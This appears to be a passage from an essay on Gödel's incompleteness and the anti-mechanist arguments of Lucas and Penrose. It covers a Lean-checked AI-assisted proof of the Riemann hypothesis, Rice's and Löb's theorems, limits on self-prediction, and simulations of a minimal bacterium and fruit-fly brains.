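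Faizal and colleagues cite genuine undecidability results in physics as evidence that T operates in nature. No algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Nor can any algorithm decide in every case whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. But these results concern infinitely large systems or unlimited stretches of time, and a computer can still calculate how a finite piece of such a system changes over the next second.

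Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, made this objection in a short comment on the paper, using the Game of Life as his example. He argues that to show nobody could simulate the universe, one would have to find a hypercomputational physical process, one that cannot reach its next state unless an undecidable question has been answered.

Redden is right about what the physicists would have to show. He is less convincing when he cites the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown hypercomputation to be physically possible, because that thesis is about human calculation. The relevant claim is the physicist David Deutsch's stronger hypothesis about physics, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to accept or reject that hypothesis.

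Even if nature did contain something non-algorithmic, the fifth step would need defending, because the builders of a simulation might live in a universe with the same non-algorithmic physics and could use it in their machine. At most, the argument would show that we are not running on an ordinary computer.

The *Journal of Holography Applications in Physics* published the paper and a discussion of its argument, and in spring 2026 it published the four physicists' reply. The original paper suggests that the process Redden asks for could be the gravitational collapse of quantum states, and cites both Penrose and Diósi. But Penrose has no law for the non-computable part of his theory, and a computer with random numbers can simulate Diósi's version.

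## Computers that prove theorems, and what they show about the argument

Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would expose a computer's lack of understanding, and he took many of his examples from mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Whether this refutes Penrose depends on whether we mean his forecast about real computers or his thesis about an idealised mathematician.

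### Checking Gödel's theorems by computer

Computers checked proofs of Gödel's theorems long before they could find difficult proofs themselves. Natarajan Shankar completed the first computer check of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. For such a check, a person writes a proof in an exact language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

The second theorem took much longer. Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, describes what was apparently the first computer check of it, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Instead of arithmetic, he used a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Formulas are nested in much the same way, so they are easier to code as sets than as products of prime powers.

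The difficulty is that the system itself has to prove the first theorem. Saitou and Noguchi point out that doing this directly in Lean would mean handling three nested formal systems. They avoided most of that work by showing that certain statements hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, such statements have proofs, so Saitou and Noguchi did not have to write them out. As far as they know, theirs is the first full check of the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. They finished both main proofs in September 2024 without any AI-generated code.

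It might seem that a computer that has verified Gödel's proof has done what Lucas said no machine could do. But Gödel's proof yields only a conditional. If L is Lean's own logic, Lean can prove

Con(L) → G(L).

To prove G(L) without assuming Con(L), Lean would have to prove Con(L), which it cannot do if L is consistent. For a weaker system such as PA, Lean can prove consistency. It can define the whole numbers, prove that the axioms of PA are true of them, and so prove both Con(PA) and G(PA). Lucas can do no more than this with PA. For L, Gödel's proof lets a person conclude only what Lean can also prove, that G(L) is true if L is consistent. The ability to follow Gödel's proof therefore does not separate people from machines.

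### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the hypothesis in a blog post that day. It says that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from what we would expect if each whole number x above 2 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others.

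Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. People could therefore check it before anyone understood it, by answering four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis?
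- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one?
- Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's own. One, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

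The fourth question leads back to Gödel's second theorem. In that blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson noted that bugs in Lean had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that there were doubts about the soundness of the logic itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered that con-leche and one other checker come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. But that proof is "relative to set theory", so it relies on an outside assumption. Any such proof for a checker that covers all of Lean's logic needs one, because showing that the checker can never accept a proof of 0 = 1 also shows that the logic is consistent, and by the second theorem a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency.

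Nobody has yet published a complete version that people can read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke and it was really about 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it passes the same kinds of check. With the help of several AI systems, he has also drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. So far, the guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

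### The system that Koellner could not vouch for

In 2018, Koellner gave the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom (PA + RH), a system whose consistency nobody could confirm. If PA is sound, this system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true.

We now know that PA + RH is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. In 2018 nobody playing Lucas's game against this system was in a position to assert that sentence. A mathematician and a program eventually supplied the missing fact using number theory, without help from Gödel's argument.

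In this case, a program can now do everything a person can. Lean can prove that PA is sound, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of its theorems, so a program that lists everything Lean's logic proves will eventually print Con(PA + RH). The proof that New Foundations is consistent followed a similar course.

Eighty-eight years after Gödel's theorem, *Incompleteness ex machina* noted that nobody knew whether famous open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis were undecidable in Gödel's sense. The Lean proof partly answers this question by showing that Lean's axioms are strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Those axioms are much stronger than PA's, though, so the proof does not by itself show that PA can prove the hypothesis too.

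### What computers can do, and what no computer could do

The forecast that computers would lack mathematical insight has held up poorly. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) counts the Riemann hypothesis as the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved with AI in about three months, after OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow in September.

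Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it without him. That is a good reason not to credit this proof to a computer alone. It applies less well to the 377 results that OpenAI released in October because, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarises, most of them came from a single prompt.

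*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) treats the thesis that no machine matches an idealised mind as a claim about what such a mind can do in principle, not about how actual minds perform. Lucas always accepted that, for any particular achievement of a mathematician, some machine could match it. If a statement has a proof in Lean's logic, a simple program that lists all of Lean's theorems will eventually print it, without any AI. So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Lucas's thesis, and a failure of AI at mathematics would not have supported it.

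The speed with which a computer found the proof is new. The listing program would be hopeless in practice, because there are more possible texts of a hundred letters than particles in the observable universe. Penrose and Feferman doubted that the mind is computational because mathematicians find proofs through insight and not by blind search. But Claude, which runs on a computer, did not work through all the possibilities either. Since a program can avoid blind search, people's ability to avoid it is no evidence that they are not programs.

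Modern AI models also weaken one of Penrose's arguments. He denied that mathematicians might follow a sound algorithm without knowing it to be sound, because he thought they would recognise its axioms and rules as correct. AI models do serious mathematics, yet nobody can read a list of axioms off the billions of numbers that make them up. They make mistakes, so they aren't sound algorithms, but they show that mathematical ability need not come from rules that anyone could inspect and approve.

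### Finding a proof and understanding it

In September 2026, before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Aaronson had already concluded that Penrose was wrong to claim that AI could never work. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he observes that Penrose and Douglas Hofstadter drew opposite conclusions about AI but agreed that self-reference would decide whether it succeeded. Hofstadter thought a mind needed "strange loops", and Penrose thought a program would always miss something about Gödel's theorem. According to Aaronson, AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss Gödel's theorem and themselves because they learned to discuss everything else. He leaves open the question of consciousness, and grants that Penrose might be right that it involves exotic physics.

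Penrose still holds that computers do not understand what they are doing, and his best reply is that finding a proof is not the same as understanding it. The Riemann proof illustrates the difference, since Lean accepted it without understanding anything and so far no mathematician has fully understood it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he thinks will take years. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last.

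However, the fact that people don't yet understand the proof tells us little about whether Claude understood it. If understanding means being able to explain an argument, simplify it and spot mistakes in it, we can test a computer for it, and the early results are mixed. Claude helped to cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and when Ravi Vakil posted it, readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. But the guide that Rubinstein is writing with AI help is still far from complete.

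There is also an older reason for thinking that computers can't understand. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, describes Turing machines as capturing the procedures that people can carry out without using their higher mental capacities. It's true that no single step of a Turing machine takes any insight. But it doesn't follow that a long computation made of such steps can't do what we use insight for. (No single neuron understands number theory, after all.)

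If understanding instead means a conscious experience of grasping the argument, the reply may be correct, and no test of a computer's output could refute it. But then Penrose can no longer use Gödel's theorem to support the reply, because his argument starts from a difference in output between mathematicians and computers, which non-computable understanding is supposed to explain. If computers without conscious experience could establish everything that mathematicians do, there would be no such difference.

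### Machines that make mistakes

In an AI system that does mathematics this way, a language model proposes proofs and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects them. These two parts relate to Gödel's theorem very differently.

The checker accepts only theorems of one fixed formal system, L. If L is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the checker will never accept, however clever the model is. Mathematicians who take Lean's certificate to show that the Riemann hypothesis is true are trusting Lean not to prove falsehoods. They therefore believe at least that L is consistent, which Lean can't prove. In this respect they go beyond Lean, as Lucas said they would. But their belief rests on stronger assumptions about sets, or on the fact that no one has found a contradiction in L so far. A second program with those assumptions about sets as axioms can also prove that L is consistent.

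The model's own statements include mistakes, so they aren't the theorems of any sound system. Aaronson noted in November that several AI results had needed to be retracted, none of them with Lean certificates. Suppose we built a formal system by taking everything the model ever says as an axiom. If the model ever contradicted itself, the system would be inconsistent and its Gödel sentence false, so a person who asserted that sentence to outdo the model would be wrong. As Turing said in 1947, the theorems count only against a machine that has to be infallible.

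The model may also withdraw a claim when Lean rejects the proof, and its makers may retrain it on the corrected version. As Putnam pointed out in 1995, Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that revise their claims, so Lucas can't refute such a model by constructing a Gödel sentence for it. This doesn't show that today's models are converging on all the truths of arithmetic.

A fallible model can even take Lucas's step. When asked about Lean, it can write out Gödel's argument, with the premise that L is probably consistent and the conclusion that G(L) is probably true. If L is consistent, G(L) is true but Lean cannot prove it. The reasons the model gives support G(L) no less than they would if a mathematician gave them.

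### Accurate, trusted and human-level

If fallibility is how a machine escapes the argument, we might ask what happens to one that never makes a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system can have at most two of three properties. The system answers questions of some kind, or says "don't know". They define the properties as follows:

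- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trust* it if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a question, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Call the system A, and let the question be whether a given program always halts. The simplest version of the proof supposes that A always replies, and gives the same reply each time. Consider this program, which can obtain its own text by the same trick as a program that prints itself:

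```python
def godel_program():
    if A(my_own_text) == "always halts":
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

1. If A replies "always halts", the program loops forever, and A is wrong.
2. So if A is accurate, it does not give that reply.
3. The program then skips the loop, returns 0 and halts.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that the program always halts. A never says so, and therefore lacks human-level reasoning.

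If A might run forever, the program could get stuck waiting for its reply. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this with a program g that takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "always halts", g runs P on these same two inputs and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, g always halts, because it runs P only when P always halts. Suppose A declared that g always halts. Given its own text and the record of that verdict, g would run itself on the same inputs over and over and never halt. The verdict would then be false, so an accurate A never gives it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar limits for planning problems and for systems that give roughly correct probabilities.

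The theorem closely resembles Gödel's claim in the Gibbs lecture that if we can prove a system sound, we can prove more than the system does, but it relies on trust instead of a soundness proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not aim to separate people from every AI system. Lean illustrates this restriction. Let A be a program that searches for a Lean proof that P always halts. A is accurate if Lean's logic is sound, and the mathematicians who rely on Lean trust A. They can therefore conclude that g always halts, but A will never find a Lean proof of this.

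This theorem doesn't rule out human-level reasoning in a system that lacks one of the other two properties. A fallible model isn't accurate. The machine Gödel described to Wang would be accurate, but nobody could establish that it was. People can't complete the fourth step without assuming that A is accurate.

The definition of human-level reasoning uses the word "provably", but Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on proofs, on experience or on both. If people trust A only because it has never yet been wrong, their conclusion about the program is no more certain than that evidence. They also use a premise that A was not given, namely that A is accurate. Lewis made the same complaint about Lucas's contest. A new system built with that premise could certify A's program, though not its own.

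The definition is demanding for people as well. Suppose a mathematician is a machine and never makes a mistake, and her colleagues know her program and trust her. They can then work out that a certain program always halts. She will never say that it does, so by this definition she lacks human-level reasoning.

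## What incompleteness limits in models of programs, brains and cells

A program's code and inputs together form a complete model of it, and anyone who has them can reproduce everything the program does. Gödel's and Turing's theorems restrict which questions a single method can answer about all programs, and what a program can predict or prove about itself, but they do not restrict this kind of reproduction. People who model living cells and brains face different obstacles.

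### Copying a program

A program's code specifies what the computer does at each step, so a second computer can copy the program's behaviour by following the same code from the same starting state. If the program takes outside input, such as keystrokes, sensor readings or random numbers, the second computer also needs a record of that input. A universal Turing machine can do this for any program, and people do it routinely when they play an old console's games on a laptop.

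This includes AI models whose workings nobody understands. A model's billions of learned numbers and the code that multiplies and adds them determine its reply to any given text, apart from any random choices. An exact copy must also add the numbers in the same order, because a different order can change the rounding. But an engineer can step through the copy's whole calculation without finding out why the model gave the answer it did.

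### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the halting problem is one of a huge family of undecidable problems. His theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, if anything, such as "returns 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

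*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that some program R could decide the property. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. Assume it lacks it (if not, use the opposite property instead), and choose some program Q that has it. To find out whether a program p halts on an input w, write a new program M that takes an input y and does the following:

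1. It runs p on w and ignores the result.
2. If that run ends, it runs Q on y and returns Q's output.

If p halts on w, M gives the same results as Q, so it has the property. If p runs forever, M never reaches the second step and outputs nothing, so it lacks the property. Running R on M would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, or about a limited run. We can find out whether a program prints anything in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The proof checker con-leche, for example, comes with a formal proof that, given certain assumptions about sets, it cannot accept a false proof. Programmers can also make proofs easier by writing in a restricted style. For example, a program that uses only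 loops with a fixed number of repetitions always halts.

For some restricted kinds of program, a method exists that always gives the right answer, but it can be very expensive. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results of this kind:

- **Systems with finitely many states.** A computer can always check a requirement such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The problem is PSPACE-complete, and known methods can take exponentially longer as the requirement gets longer.
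- **Neural networks made of ReLU units**, which replace negative numbers with zero. Even simple questions about their outputs are NP-complete, so they are as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.
- **A simplified kind of transformer**, the design behind language models. Here even simple questions are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst cases the memory needed grows exponentially.

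The paper accepts that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model that reads texts of limited length, because one could in principle test the model on every possible text. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and pieces of words, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts that are a thousand pieces long, so testing them all would take more computation than anyone could do in practice. Questions about the model can become undecidable if it can read from and write to unlimited outside memory.

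### Predicting oneself

Suppose that someone writes a function called `predict`, which takes the text of a program and returns what that program will return. Now consider this program, in which `my_own_text` stands for code that reconstructs the program's full text, including the text of `predict`:

```python
def contrary():
    if predict(my_own_text) == "tea":
        return "coffee"
    return "tea"
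```

The program `contrary` returns "coffee" if `predict` returns "tea", and returns "tea" if `predict` returns anything else. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so `predict` can avoid a mistake only by never answering. If `predict` works by simulation, it never answers, because it simulates `contrary`, which calls `predict`, which simulates `contrary`, and so on.

An outside observer, however, can run the program and see what it returns. The argument depends on the program consulting the prediction before it acts. A contrary friend can prove you wrong if you tell them what they are about to order, but not if you keep your forecast in a sealed envelope. `contrary` follows fixed rules, so the argument doesn't depend on free will or chance.

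Giving probabilities instead of definite answers does not solve the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that tests whether an AI system, when asked about that program, replies "halts" more than half the time. They use it to show that for any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system must always decline to answer about it.

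A similar argument shows that no predictor can be much faster than simulation for every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any large number n and determine, in at most n/2 steps, what the program would return within n steps. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own first n steps, gets the answer with nearly half of them left, and returns a different result than the one predicted. Some programs do allow shortcuts. For example, we can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million without doing all the additions.

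A program can nevertheless contain its whole code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, says that for any program f that takes a text and some data x, there is a program e for which

e(x) = f(text of e, x).

In other words, f can do whatever it likes with a program's text, and e does the same with its own. To construct e, write p[t] for the program p with its first input permanently set to the text t. Let g be the program defined by

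g(t, x) = f(text of t[t], x),

and let e be g[g]. Then e(x) is g(g, x), which by definition is f(text of g[g], x). Since g[g] is e, this is f(text of e, x), as required.

If f prints the text, e is a program that prints itself. But f could also count the letters in the text, look for mistakes in it, or run it for a thousand steps. In the last case, e simulates itself using a complete and correct model, but the simulation takes more than a thousand steps, so the simulated copy is always behind the original. A program can therefore have a perfect description of itself and still be unable to use it to predict in time what it will do next.

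### Certifying oneself

Could a formal system at least prove that it is reliable? For a system F and a sentence A, the statement

Prov(⌜A⌝) → A

means that if F proves A, then A is true. If F is sound, this holds for every A. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that F can prove the statement only if F can already prove A. The result follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. Let F′ be F with "not A" added as an axiom.
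2. F′ can then derive that F does not prove A, because if F did, A would be true.
3. If F′ were inconsistent, F could prove A by assuming "not A" and deriving a contradiction. F′ can follow this reasoning. Since it has derived that F does not prove A, it concludes that F′ is consistent.
4. F′ has now proved its own consistency, and by the second theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. So F′ is inconsistent, which means that F proves A.

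A system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only when it can prove A itself. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it can prove the conjecture. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1.

This matters for a program that acts only on what it can prove in F and has to decide whether to hand its work to a new version. If the new version also uses F, the old one may be able to prove that both accept exactly the same proofs, and so that the change will introduce no new errors. But it cannot prove in general that whatever the new version proves will be true. It could prove this about a version with sufficiently weaker axioms, much as set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, but that version could then prove less.

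Löb's theorem still allows many other guarantees. A program may be able to prove that it never runs out of memory, or that it checks every line of a proof before accepting it. People can prove the program sound using stronger axioms, or come to trust it because it has made no mistakes so far.

### A simulated bacterium

Biologists who model a cell are outside it, so they do not face the problems of self-prediction and self-certification. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed model of a whole cell so far. The model simulates JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, a bacterium from the J. Craig Venter Institute with 493 genes, few more than it needs to grow and divide. Its chromosome is a single loop of about 543,000 base pairs, the letters of DNA.

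The model combines several methods, which exchange results as the simulation runs. It represents the chromosome as a chain of beads pushed about by random collisions, with each bead standing for ten base pairs. Proteins and RNA molecules are individual particles that move and react on a three-dimensional grid. Genes are copied into RNA at random times, and differential equations describe the chemistry that supplies energy and raw materials.

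*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that a team simulated 50 cells, and that the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, which lasts 105 minutes. The model also gave realistic ribosome numbers and RNA lifetimes. Not all of this agreement is independent evidence, because the team used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated ones grew. Many of the events happen by chance, so every simulated cell is different, and the model predicts how cells vary rather than what a particular cell will do.

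Simulating each cell cycle took four to six days on two graphics processors, up to about eighty times longer than the bacterium needs. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* puts the total at about 15,000 processor-hours. It also notes that the model leaves out polysomes (groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA molecule at once) and therefore produces too little of some large proteins. Basic knowledge is also missing, as JCVI still counted 92 genes in Syn3A whose function was unclear in 2022.

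The least realistic part of the model was the separation of the two copies of the chromosome before the cell divides. The team pushed them apart with an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons. In a follow-up study, Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, tried to do without it. SMC complexes are molecular machines that attach to DNA and pull it into loops. If N of them work on a chromosome of length L, each pulling in v base pairs per second for τ seconds before it falls off, the fraction of the chromosome in loops is roughly

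Nvτ / L.

Maytin and colleagues tried 27 combinations of N, v and τ. The chromosomes separated by themselves when this number was above 1, with two exceptions. One simulation succeeded at 0.92 and another failed at 1.29.

Maytin and colleagues had also noticed that looping squeezed the DNA into a tight ball in the earlier whole-cell simulations, whereas in images of real cells it fills the whole cell. To loosen it, they temporarily made the simulated DNA three times as thick as normal. They suggest that the model might lack some physics, such as the electrical repulsion between strands of DNA, or that the DNA might spread out by itself in a longer simulation. It was practical to simulate only microseconds of the DNA's random motion for every two seconds of the cell's life.

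Neither explanation involves incompleteness. These failures also don't support Rosen, who held that no program could capture the loop in which a cell's catalysts make one another. The simulated ribosomes make proteins that go into new ribosomes, and the program can still calculate the cell's next state. Programmers could add the polysomes and the missing physics.

### Simulated fly brains

Models of the fruit fly's brain start from a *connectome*, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a male fly's connectome, released in September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The map includes the nerve cord, which links the brain to the legs and wings.

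A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong or how fast those synapses are. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Philip Shiu and his colleagues dealt with this in an influential 2024 model by giving every neuron the same electrical properties and making the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses. They used a single scaling constant, which they found by trial and error. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that incoming signals raise or lower and that otherwise drifts back to −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

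Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied these rules to the 172,433 neurons in a female fly's brain and nerve cord without adjusting any settings. They tested 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew and wrote down beforehand what would count as success. Seven passed, four failed, and the other four worked only under special conditions or gave results that were hard to interpret.

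Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and let it walk through nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. It reached 95% of them on average. A network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the body reached 2%. So both the real wiring and feedback from the senses matter. The link between brain and body is still crude, however. Stronger activity in the leg neurons on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

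One of the problem pathways makes a fly jump when something looms over it. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump, but in the model it failed to activate the neuron that drives the jumping muscle. In a real fly, electrical junctions also join the two cells, but the wiring diagram, or connectome, doesn't record them. The pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for the junctions.

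Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to a model of a fly brain with 139,248 neurons. The model fully reproduced 8 of 13 earlier results, partly reproduced 3 and failed on 2. Learning took place at 18,674 connections that carry information about odours and that a dopamine signal could weaken. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis simulated punishment by activating 12 dopamine neurons directly. After 30 pairings of an odour with this punishment, the response to that odour in the neurons that make a fly approach it fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second.

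Both models at first gave almost the same response to every odour, because certain neurons spread excitation through the part of the brain that first processes smells. Asis made 44 of these neurons inhibitory, then multiplied the strength of a later set of connections by eight because too few cells were responding. Minnick and colleagues instead cut the output of the same kind of neuron to 15% of the original. Both repairs made the responses to different odours more distinct, and the wiring diagram alone could not show which was closer to the truth. Such choices affect the results. When Asis multiplied by six instead of eight, the learning effect fell by about half.

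Realistic behaviour doesn't show that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's nerve signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot explain how flies walk. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is biologically meaningless, because the translating network did all the learning. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected a complete fly brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Several behaviours in that body would likewise not be enough to establish the claim.

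For models as simple as these, researchers mostly lack measurements of how strong each synapse is, how each kind of neuron behaves, and how nerves connect to muscles and senses. Computing power is less of a problem, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip. For the human brain, researchers also lack the map, and Januszewski and Jain write that mapping its 86 billion neurons is not yet possible.

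All these difficulties would remain even if every truth of arithmetic had a proof. Calculating what a simulated cell or brain does over the next hour is a finite task, so undecidability does not apply. If the brain used the non-computable physics that Penrose proposes, a program simulating it might keep making errors even after researchers had measured everything relevant. Today's models have too many ordinary gaps for researchers to tell whether this happens.

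### Rounding errors in chaotic systems

The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) makes a different complaint about digital simulation in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. Computers round numbers, and in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome. Highfield describes work by Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang on a very simple chaotic rule, in which a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly multiplied by a constant, keeping only the part after the decimal point each time.

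When the constant is 2, ordinary computer arithmetic goes badly wrong:

```python
x = 0.1
for step in range(60):
    x = (2 * x) % 1
print(x)
```

The correct values repeat 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 forever, with 0.6 at step 60, but the program prints 0.0. Computers normally store 0.1 as the nearest available fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, in this case 2⁵⁵. Each doubling cancels one factor of 2, so after 55 steps x is exactly zero and stays there. Highfield reports that other constants can give results that look plausible but contain significant errors, and that storing more digits does not fix the problem.

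He is right about any fixed number of digits, since extra digits only delay the collapse. But a digital computer does not have to fix the number. If the program stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10, it gets 0.6. For other starting numbers, it can calculate more digits when it needs them. Each doubling loses one binary digit of accuracy, so knowing x to 20 binary digits after n steps requires n + 20 digits at the start. The computer can therefore simulate the rule to any stated accuracy for any number of steps, provided we can supply the starting number to enough digits.

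Nobody can measure the starting state of a real brain or cell precisely enough. The same limit would affect an analogue computer, because nobody could set its starting voltages precisely enough either. Modellers can still try to get the typical behaviour right. For the doubling rule, adding a random digit to the end of the number after every step is enough to keep x moving about as it should. In more complicated models, they can check whether the results change when they use more digits.

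### Whether a simulated mind would be conscious

Highfield raises the problem of chaos because he doubts that digital computers could reproduce a conscious mind. But even if a program calculated everything a brain does, that would not settle whether the program was conscious. Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness into three levels, by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, the procedure it follows, or the physical material that carries out the procedure.

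Incompleteness could be relevant only to the first level, which includes the objection that consciousness requires an ability no computer has. The objection that consciousness needs analogue processing fits best on the second level. Someone who holds it can accept that a digital computer would produce the same outputs as a brain, but say that it would merely emulate the process. The third level includes claims that consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic field or on being alive. Someone who accepts one of these could agree that a simulation reproduces every neuron's spikes exactly and still deny that it feels anything.
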